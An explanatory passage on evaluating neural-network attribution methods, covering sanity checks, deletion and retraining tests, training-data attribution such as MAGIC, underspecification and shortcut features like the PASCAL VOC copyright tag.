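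*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a network can predict the disease better by adjusting for age, and an attribution method will then assign importance to age. A doctor could wrongly conclude that the network is faulty or that older people are more at risk. The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. If a hiring network gives weight to gender, it may be using gender to predict performance, or it may be removing the influence of gender from another feature.

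Haufe and colleagues regard it as a failure when a suppressor gets credit, because people take a high score to mean that the feature is related to the target. But the score correctly reflects the network, which does use the column. The mistake is to conclude from the negative score that heavy lorries carry less.

The credit for x2 helps the haulier decide which columns to keep. Someone who checked each column separately for correlation with the cargo would find none for x2 and drop it, and the error would rise from 0 to 0.5 even after retraining. But x2 is useless without the loaded weight, so a high score does not mean it is always worth collecting. Because a column's value depends on the others, the haulier has to compare sets of columns rather than single ones.

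One remedy for suppressors, known as Pattern, replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the lorry example this is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then converts its weights in a similar way. On a benchmark called XAI-TRIS, it consistently did better than the other methods and gave less false credit. These scores are useful for finding which features are related to the target, but not for deciding which to delete. A haulier who dropped every column with a score of zero would lose x2, which the model needs to make perfect predictions.

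### Randomizing the weights

Testing attribution scores against a planted answer requires a specially made dataset. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks that work with ordinary data and applied them to saliency maps, which show the attribution scores of an image's pixels as a picture.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of attribution maps. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot depend on it. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

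The gradient maps changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a neural network. People had found these maps convincing partly because they showed the object so clearly.

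With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but randomizing the layers scrambled the signs of the scores almost immediately. These signs show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the picture itself remains visible in the scores.

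*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how much these checks prove, showing that their results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This evidence gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

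Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two further objections. First, a map of pure random noise scores extremely well on the weight check, because two such maps never resemble each other. Second, randomizing the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in a photograph, no later layer can respond to it either. A correct map must then show the lake as irrelevant both before and after randomization, and the check can penalize the method for that similarity.

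Binder and colleagues also found that the weight check ranks methods differently from tests that cover parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. In the covering tests, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient. They accept that a good map should depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change.

The check therefore works best for rejecting methods. If a map stays the same when all the weights are random, it cannot show what the network learned, but a map that changes may still be wrong. Researchers still use the check to support new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity between its maps before and after randomization as a sign that they show which parts of the image the model uses, although noisy maps would also have low similarity.

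*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) gives more recent evidence against Guided Backpropagation, from a test that does not use random weights. The test compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen wrong class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Guided Backpropagation averaged 0.98 and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline averaged 0.61. Two classes may well depend on some of the same pixels, but maps as similar as Guided Backpropagation's can hardly explain why the network chose one class over the other.

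### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the pixels of an image in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the scores are good, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both tests work on any network and don't require knowing beforehand which pixels matter.

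The usual objection is that the altered images do not resemble the training data. If a network was trained on ordinary photographs, its output may fall because the grey patches are unfamiliar, rather than because they hide features it uses. To reduce this problem, Binder and colleagues filled the patches from a blurred copy of the image, and Kavak and Wachinger used the average colour of the training images. Neither method produces a natural photograph, and the result can depend on the choice of filler. Other researchers remove the features and retrain the network, which has its own difficulties.

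The tests also handle duplicated information badly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an output that is on if either of two features is on, like an alarm with two smoke detectors. When both features are on, removing one doesn't change the output, so the test treats whichever feature it removes first as useless.

Suppressors cause the opposite error if the aim is to find features related to the target. In the lorry example, replacing the empty weight with its average of 9 tonnes raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, so a method that scores x2 highly will do well in a deletion test. Haufe and colleagues point out that attribution methods and the tests of them share this limitation. Some methods, such as occlusion, calculate their scores by removing features, so a deletion test partly repeats their own calculation.

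Bolaños and colleagues checked a deletion test against a known answer by training a network to count the kick-drum hits in sequences of ten drum sounds, where they knew when each hit occurred. For this network, SHAP ranked best of the methods on the deletion test but worst when compared with the true positions of the hits. Most of a hit's sound comes at its start, so the marked positions included some near-silence that was of little use for counting. When the researchers counted only the beginning of each hit, all the methods appeared more accurate, but their order stayed the same.

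### The disagreement problem

Someone with a real dataset usually has no known answer to check attribution scores against. Krishna and colleagues compared attribution methods on real datasets and found that many differ significantly in which features they rate as important, which they called the disagreement problem.

Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. They too found that the methods often disagreed about the two most important features for a given person. But when they compared the methods' scores for a single feature across people, the scores from most methods correlated strongly, except those from methods that use only plain gradients.

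They attribute most of the disagreement to baselines. Suppose a network computes x1 + x2, where x1 averages 0 and x2 averages 2. For the input (1, 2), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives scores of 1 and 2, so x2 ranks first. With the averages as the baseline, the scores are 1 and 0, so x1 ranks first. But the two scores for x2 differ by 2 for every input, so they are perfectly correlated across inputs.

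Differences in baseline explain how methods can agree about the pattern and disagree about the ranking, but they explain it fully only when the features' effects add together, as they did in the simulations. In the bicycle workshop, where frames and wheels work only together, changing the baseline could move all the credit from one feature to the other. It makes sense to give all methods the same baseline before comparing them on real data. Any remaining disagreement then comes from something else, such as how each method divides the effects of feature combinations.

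### Criteria that contradict each other

Tests of faithfulness can disagree as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show this with three common criteria:

- *Infidelity* measures how far the scores are from the actual changes in output when features change. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall in output when only the top-scoring features remain. Lower is better.
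- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in output when the top-scoring features are gone. Higher is better.

Their example is a model with four features that are either on or off. With all four on, the output is 20, and switching off a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. Here are three possible explanations of the output of 20:

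| Explanation | Scores | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A has a perfect infidelity score because its scores match the effects of switching off each feature alone. But if only its top two features remain, the output drops from 20 to 1, which gives it the worst sufficiency. The explanations rank A, B, C by infidelity and C, B, A by comprehensiveness, while B has the best sufficiency.

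Shanklin and colleagues chose these numbers to produce a conflict, so the example doesn't show how often one occurs. The drum test and the dispute over Guided Backpropagation show that tests also conflict on trained networks. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria check different claims. "These features are enough for the prediction" and "the prediction fails without these features" can each be true when the other is false. More careful measurement would not show which criterion is correct, so people have to choose one based on what they will use the explanation for.

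In the United States, a lender who refuses a loan must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a lender that gives only two reasons will list missed payments and enquiries.

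Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons. If that figure is wrong, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it would fail if the penalty applied whenever either factor was bad. When both were bad, correcting only one would leave the score unchanged, so neither would appear in the letter.

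The estate agent faces a similar choice. The agent can delete columns safely only by knowing how much worse the predictions become without them, which is closer to comprehensiveness. A short form for new listings requires a few columns that predict well without the others, which is closer to sufficiency. The columns that do best on one measure may not do best on the other.

### Do more elaborate paths help?

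Kavak and Wachinger used a set of such criteria to examine a recent family of attribution methods. The images along the straight path of Integrated Gradients can look unnatural, so several newer methods follow a curved path, which a generative model produces to make the intermediate images look more realistic. Their developers reported large improvements, but these methods usually also changed the baseline from a black image to random noise that the generative model had matched to the input image. Either change could have caused the improvements.

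Completeness gives a mathematical reason to suspect the baseline. Changing the baseline changes the total that the scores must add up to, whereas taking a different path between the same baseline and image can only move credit from one pixel to another. If the network's output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, every path gives the same scores.

To separate the two effects, they kept the generated baselines and straightened the paths. They made 48 comparisons for each of two generative models, using three image datasets, two image classifiers and up to nine criteria. With the first model, the straight path did significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. With the second, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. The rest showed no clear difference. The curved paths had no consistent advantage, although those from the second model always did better on one criterion.

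They also gave each image a baseline generated for a different image. This improved the results in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in 7, so matching the baseline to the image did not help either. Random noise worked about as well as the generated baselines, or better.

Averaging over 16 noise baselines gave the best results of all 15 methods on seven of the nine criteria:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
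|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, one noise baseline | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Averaging takes 16 times as many gradient calculations as using a single baseline, but the single noise baseline gives most of the improvement in the deletion test.

Part of that improvement may come from the design of the test, which replaces deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images. Random noise averages to mid-grey, which is probably closer to that colour than black is, so the scores and the test may measure similar changes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the noise baselines also made the maps more specific to the class and placed the highest scores on the object more often, and neither measurement involves deleting pixels.

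The benchmark covers only images, but it is also easy to separate the effect of the baseline from that of the path with a table of house sales. The estate agent can keep the straight path, change the baseline from zero to the column averages or to several real houses, and see whether the ranking of the columns changes before trying a more complicated method.

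## Evidence from training the network again

Changing the baseline of an attribution method changes the scores but not the network. Finding out what shaped the weights requires changing the conditions of training. The most direct test is to change one thing, train the network again, and compare the results. If the estate agent deletes the floor area column and the new network predicts just as well, good predictions evidently don't require that column.

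The comparison works only if the other differences between the two networks are small. Even two networks trained on the same data differ if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. To attribute a difference to a column or a house, one has to know how large a difference the seed alone makes.

### Changing only the seed or one example

Two networks can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* for classifiers with two labels, where the sign of the output determines the label. For any such classifier and any function g that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the gradient of g everywhere except very close to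 the boundary between the labels.

The proof shifts g up where the label is positive and down where it is negative. Suppose a network labels houses as expensive if they are larger than 100 square metres, and let g be the distance from the centre, which is never more than 10 kilometres. The output is distance + 1 for the larger houses, which is always positive, and distance − 11 for the smaller ones, which is always negative. The label still depends only on floor area, but the gradient is 0 for area and 1 for distance. The gradient shows that area matters only in a thin band around 100 square metres, where the output has to pass through zero.

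Training is unlikely to produce anything so contrived, so Black and colleagues also measured how much trained networks differ. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks with different seeds, and another 500 that differed only in which one example they left out of the training set. For pairs of networks, they compared the five features with the largest gradients on the same test case. For reference, they made the same comparison between different test cases in one network.

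| Dataset | Shared top-five features, different seeds | Shared, one example left out | Shared, different cases in one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Seizures | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin dose | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese credit | 76% | 91% | 55% |
| Adult income | 83% | 89% | 46% |

In the German credit data, two networks shared little more than one of their top five features for the same applicant. This overlap was hardly larger than the overlap between one network's top features for two different applicants. The predictions also varied with the seed. For 57% of the test applicants, at least two of 24 networks with different seeds gave different decisions. In the other datasets, two of which consisted of images, this happened for 4% to 10% of cases.

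The data may not be the only cause, since the networks for German credit and seizures had three hidden layers and those for the other tables had one or two. The results vary too much between datasets to assume either stability or instability without checking. Black and colleagues found that averaging the gradients of several networks made them more consistent, much as DASH does with SHAP values.

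### Equally accurate networks that use different features

Different gradients are weak evidence that two networks rely on different features, because a gradient describes only very small changes. Stronger evidence comes from changing the inputs and seeing how the outputs change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, did this with networks that differed only in their seeds. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other data.

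Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so both models fit the early data perfectly. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, while the second predicts 15%. The starting values determine which model training finds.

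The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted which networks would do best on the pixelated ones.

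D'Amour and colleagues tested a specific feature, gender, in the language model BERT. They trained BERT from scratch five times, then made 20 versions of each copy by training it further on a particular task, which gave 100 networks per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession, they checked whether the network rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". They then correlated this preference with the share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across networks, although all of them did about equally well on the task. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

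So how much a network relied on gender depended partly on the seed, not only on the data. This suggests that retraining with several seeds can help a developer choose a remedy. If every network relies on an unwanted feature, the dataset or the type of network probably encourages it, and better data may help. If only some do, the developer can test each network directly for the behaviour and keep one that doesn't show it.

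### Changing the type of model

The type of model can matter as much as the seed. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model, logistic regression, on 24 datasets. For test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, the study compared the SHAP scores of each pair of models, making 93,510 comparisons. The scores had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, a share the paper calls the *lottery rate*. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

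These comparisons included no neural networks, which appear in a smaller experiment:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Lottery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural network and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

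Two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than with a different kind of model. Thackshanaramana B attributes most disagreement to the type of model, but concedes that this doesn't explain the disagreement between the two neural networks and suspects that randomness in training caused it.

The study's main evidence that its results are not due to chance is that XGBoost, a tree method, produced perfectly correlated scores when trained twice on the same data with different seeds. But with its default settings, which the study used in its main experiment, XGBoost makes no random selection of rows or columns, so the second run may have produced the same model again. The study also calculated SHAP values with one program for trees and another for logistic regression, which could explain some of the gap between them. The results cover tabular data with two possible labels, and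 most of them use SHAP. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

### Leaving out a feature

To test a feature, one can delete its column and train again:

importance of feature i = test loss after training without column i − test loss after training with all columns

Unlike permutation importance, this gives the network a chance to learn to use the remaining columns instead.

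The duplicate garage columns show the difference. Suppose a garage adds 20,000 euros to a house's price, half the houses have one, and the other columns contain no information about garages. The table shows the rise in mean squared error, with prices in thousands of euros.

| Test | First column | Second column | Both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, network uses only the first | 200 | 0 | 200 |
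| Shuffle, network uses both equally | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Delete and retrain | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Deleting either column doesn't increase the error, because the new network gets the same information from the other. Deleting both raises the mean squared error by 100, because the network then prices every house as if it had an average garage and is always 10,000 euros off. Shuffling both together raises the error by twice as much, because half the houses keep the right information and the other half get the wrong information, which puts their prices off by 20,000 euros.

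The zeros are the correct answer for an agent who wants to know which single column to stop collecting. Unlike the shuffling results, they don't depend on which column the first network happened to use. But the agent has to test the other columns again after each deletion, because the remaining garage column now scores 100.

Variation between seeds makes small effects hard to measure. Suppose deleting a column raises the mean squared error by 20, and the error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 40. To make the rise twice its standard error, the agent needs about 32 runs with the column and 32 without it. This may take minutes with a small table, but the developers of a large language model can't train it that many times.

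Deleting a column can leave accuracy unchanged on one group of test cases but reduce it on another. Many genetic variants are nearly collinear, so people who build linear predictors from them usually keep one variant from each correlated group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. All did about equally well on British test subjects. On other subjects their errors varied far more, and the rank correlation between the predictors' results on the two groups was only 0.135. Presumably a variant can be a good substitute for its neighbours in one population and a worse one in another. If the agent plans to use the network in a second city, the test has to include houses from that city.

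### Removing the highest-scoring pixels

Testing pixels one at a time would take far too many training runs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore remove many together, in the order that an attribution method ranks them. Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
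2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, highest scores first, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the average with the result of removing pixels at random.

Retraining avoids the deletion test's problem with unfamiliar grey patches. With 90% of pixels removed at random, a network trained on intact ImageNet photographs classified 0.5% of images correctly, while a network trained on the altered images classified 63.53% correctly.

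The accuracies after 90% removal and retraining were as follows. A good method should produce a low figure.

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None removed | 76.68% |
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced the retrained network's accuracy less than removing random ones. The two successful methods add noise to the image 15 times and calculate the gradient each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring helps partly because it keeps pixels with large negative scores from ending up at the bottom of the ranking. But squaring a single gradient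 helped only slightly, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why the combination worked.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported similar results on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed according to DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Methods that mark smooth regions did much better, and smoothing the scores of one of the paper's own methods improved its result. This suggests that ROAR results depend partly on the shape of the removed area. A network can often reconstruct a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole region. The grey pixels may also reveal the class, because removing a bird's pixels can leave a grey outline of the bird.

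The most serious objection is that the retrained network is a different network. Suppose the original network uses only the first garage column, and an attribution method correctly gives that column all the credit. When ROAR removes the column, the retrained network uses the second one instead and accuracy stays the same, which makes the correct scores look worthless.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that redundancy can hide a feature's importance. They reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network, and that removing more and more pixels will show a sharp drop once no copy of the information is left. In photographs, though, nearly all the information is repeated, as the 63.53% shows. ROAR's poor results for the gradient methods are therefore weak evidence about what the original network used, and better evidence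 about which pixels carry information that the rest of the image lacks. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes a similar distinction, saying that ROAR is about which variables matter to the model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction. Someone choosing columns for a new network wants to know which ones matter to accuracy.

### Estimating the influence of each training example

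Deleting one training example at a time takes as many training runs as there are examples, so training-data attribution estimates the results instead.

The usual approach gives each example a multiplier m on its loss. With m = 1 the example counts normally, and with m = 0 it is absent. The *influence* of an example is the rate at which some result, such as the loss on one test house, changes when its multiplier changes slightly. The estimate for any altered training set is then

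predicted result = original result + Σ influenceᵢ × (mᵢ − 1)

The simplest possible model, which predicts the average training price for every house, shows how this works. Suppose the training prices are 100, 200 and 600, so the prediction is 300. The influence of an example on this prediction is its price minus the average, divided by the number of examples. For the most expensive house, it is (600 − 300) / 3 = 100. The estimated prediction without that house is therefore 300 − 100 = 200, but the true one is 150, the average of 100 and 200. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because the method extends a straight line from a slight change to complete removal. With 1,000 houses, the error would be only a thousandth of the true change.

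For a neural network, the difficulty is to calculate the influence. The classical formula looks only at the finished network. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, removing example i from n examples changes the test loss by about

(1/n) × (gradient of the test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on example i)

Here the gradients are with respect to the weights, and H is the table of second derivatives of the training loss. H measures how sharply the loss on the other examples rises as the weights move away from a minimum. For a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so methods such as EK-FAC approximate it. A network's loss may also have many minima, and training often stops before reaching one.

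Ilyas and colleagues introduced *datamodels* in 2022. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data, then fitted a linear model to predict a network's output based on which examples were in its training subset. The method works like LIME, but with training examples in place of features. It requires many training runs, most of which a later method, TRAK, replaces with compressed gradients from a few trained networks.

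Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence exactly by working backwards through the entire training run:

1. Calculate the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final weights.
2. Go back to the last training step, and work out how a slightly larger multiplier on each example in that step would have changed the test loss.
3. Use the chain rule to find the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights before that step.
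4. Repeat for each earlier step, and add up the contributions of each example.

An intermediate method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and second derivatives as constant within each.

### How well the estimates predict real retraining

The standard test is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers choose random subsets of the training data, train a network on each, and calculate the rank correlation between the actual and predicted losses for each test example. The score is the average of these correlations. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), tests of this kind typically require hundreds or thousands of training runs.

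When Ilyas and Engstrom left out a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights that they trained further on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they left out more data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear estimate.

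Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, confirmed the difference with their own software. They trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text 400 times and compared four methods:

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few points in the training run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished network | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished network, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

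Ilyas and Engstrom obtain MAGIC's high scores with the seed fixed, so MAGIC predicts how one particular network would have turned out with other training data. Most earlier methods try to predict the average over seeds. This difference favours MAGIC, although such a large gap in scores probably has other causes too. The fixed seed is the right choice for finding out why a network already in use makes a mistake. Someone who wants to know which records will help the next network needs the average, which requires running MAGIC with several seeds.

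How much the seed matters depends on the task. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance due to the seed with the variance due to the choice of training subset. The ratio was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task. On CIFAR-10, in other words, a new seed changed the results more than a new selection of examples did. This noise lowers the measured correlation:

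measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ratio / number of seeds per subset)

Even a perfect prediction of the average would score only 0.48 on CIFAR-10 with one seed per subset, and 0.77 with five. Scores from experiments with different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable without correcting for the noise between seeds. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate this noise from two seeds per subset. Their method reproduced the usual five-seed score with between a half and a fifth of the training runs.

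Adding up individual influences can also give wrong predictions when examples can replace one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with four groups of examples, which can be adapted to house sales. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are sales in the north of a city, groups 3 and 4 are sales in the south, and a network succeeds only if it has trained on at least one group from each half. Removing any single group makes no difference, nor does removing 1 and 3, but removing 1 and 2 makes the network fail. The four groups play symmetric roles, so they should all get the same score, and any sum of scores therefore predicts the same effect for both pairs. The groups are redundant in the same way as the duplicate garage columns, except that they are rows of the data.

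### The cost for large models

Explaining one test result with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. On CIFAR-10 this took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, the computation TRAK and EK-FAC need hardly grows with the number of test results, whereas explaining a thousand results separately with MAGIC would take as much as several thousand training runs. Combining the results first avoids this. For example, an estate agent who asks which sales raised the total error over all test houses has only one result to explain.

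MAGIC also needs the intermediate states of the training run, and the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen have often released only the final weights. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can then apply MAGIC only to further training they do themselves. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which sometimes means adjusting the training procedure. For very large training sets, they recommend TrackStar because it compresses the gradients before storing them, although it was the least accurate of the four methods they tested.

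Another way to reduce computation is to do the most demanding work on a small model. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes AirRep, a model that learns to estimate influence from examples. Its developers trained it only on data from a language model with half a billion weights, then applied it to models with up to seven billion. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data influence models consistently across scale, which supports this approach. However, a small model cannot reveal the sources of an ability that only the large one has.

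### From examples to features

All these methods produce one score per training example, because the multiplier applies to the whole example. A sale could have a large influence because of its floor area, its garage or a mistyped price, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

One way to study a feature is to add up the influence of all training examples that share it, such as every house with a garage. The total estimates how the network would change if it were trained without those houses, though the effect of removing them together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Leaving out the houses also removes their other features, so if most houses with garages are large, the total partly reflects size.

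In language models, influence can be divided more finely, because the training loss has a separate term for each token (a word or part of a word). Quirke and colleagues further trained a model with seven billion weights on 130 million tokens, most of them from texts related to biosecurity. They used MAGIC to score each token's influence on a biosecurity test. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the most influence and retrained, the test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. Retraining therefore confirmed the scores, which is good evidence that influence can be traced to parts of an example. But the scores apply to tokens as labels the model learned to predict, not as input features. A house has only one label, its price, so this method would not separate the influence of its columns.

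The backward calculation in MAGIC can in principle also provide a gradient for every entry in the training table, with one number for each house and column. Each number estimates how the result would change if that entry had been slightly different, say 81 square metres instead of 80. Koh and Liang used an earlier form of this gradient to design their invisible changes to a training image. Of the methods here, it comes closest to measuring how input features shaped the weights, but like other gradients it doesn't show the effect of losing a whole column.

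Scores for whole examples can still help someone find features that no column records. In the dataset with the unrecorded sea views, the most influential sales would probably be those of houses with a sea view, and an agent who looked up the addresses would see what the houses had in common.

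## Networks found to rely on the wrong feature

A sea view raises the price of a house almost anywhere, so an estate agent would want the network to use it. Other features predict the label only because of how someone put the dataset together. A feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not where people will use the network is called a *shortcut feature*. Researchers have found several trained models relying on shortcut features, and the usual test scores had not shown the problem.

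### Why a test score hides a shortcut

Suppose the estate agent wants a network that sorts houses into expensive and cheap, and merges the records of two branches to train it. Every house has a reference number that starts with the number of the branch. Branch 1 sold 90% of the expensive houses and 10% of the cheap ones. A network that looks only at the first digit then achieves

accuracy = share of expensive houses × 0.9 + share of cheap houses × 0.9 = 0.9

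The agent sets aside a random fifth of the records as a test set. Apart from chance variation, branch 1 sold 90% of the expensive houses and 10% of the cheap ones in this fifth too, so the test accuracy is also 90%. A larger test set would only measure the 90% more precisely. But if branch 1 starts to sell equal numbers of expensive and cheap houses, the network will still classify all of that branch's houses as expensive and get half of them wrong.

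The test set does contain a clue, because the network misclassifies every expensive house from branch 2 and every cheap house from branch 1. To find this out, the agent has to suspect that the branch matters and split the test set by branch. Even that fails if branch 1 sold all the expensive houses and branch 2 all the cheap ones. The dataset then has no exceptions, and accuracy on it cannot distinguish a network that relies on the digit from one that relies on the house itself.

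### A photographer's tag and a strip of sky

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models trained on such photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.) One model was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarizes small patches of the image and feeds the result into a linear model. The two models recognized horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.60 out of 100 for the network and 80.45 for the older model.

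In the attribution maps, made with LRP, the network's high scores fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the network, so the famous example of a black box relying on a copyright tag is the Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network was less susceptible partly because its developers had first trained it on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied dataset.

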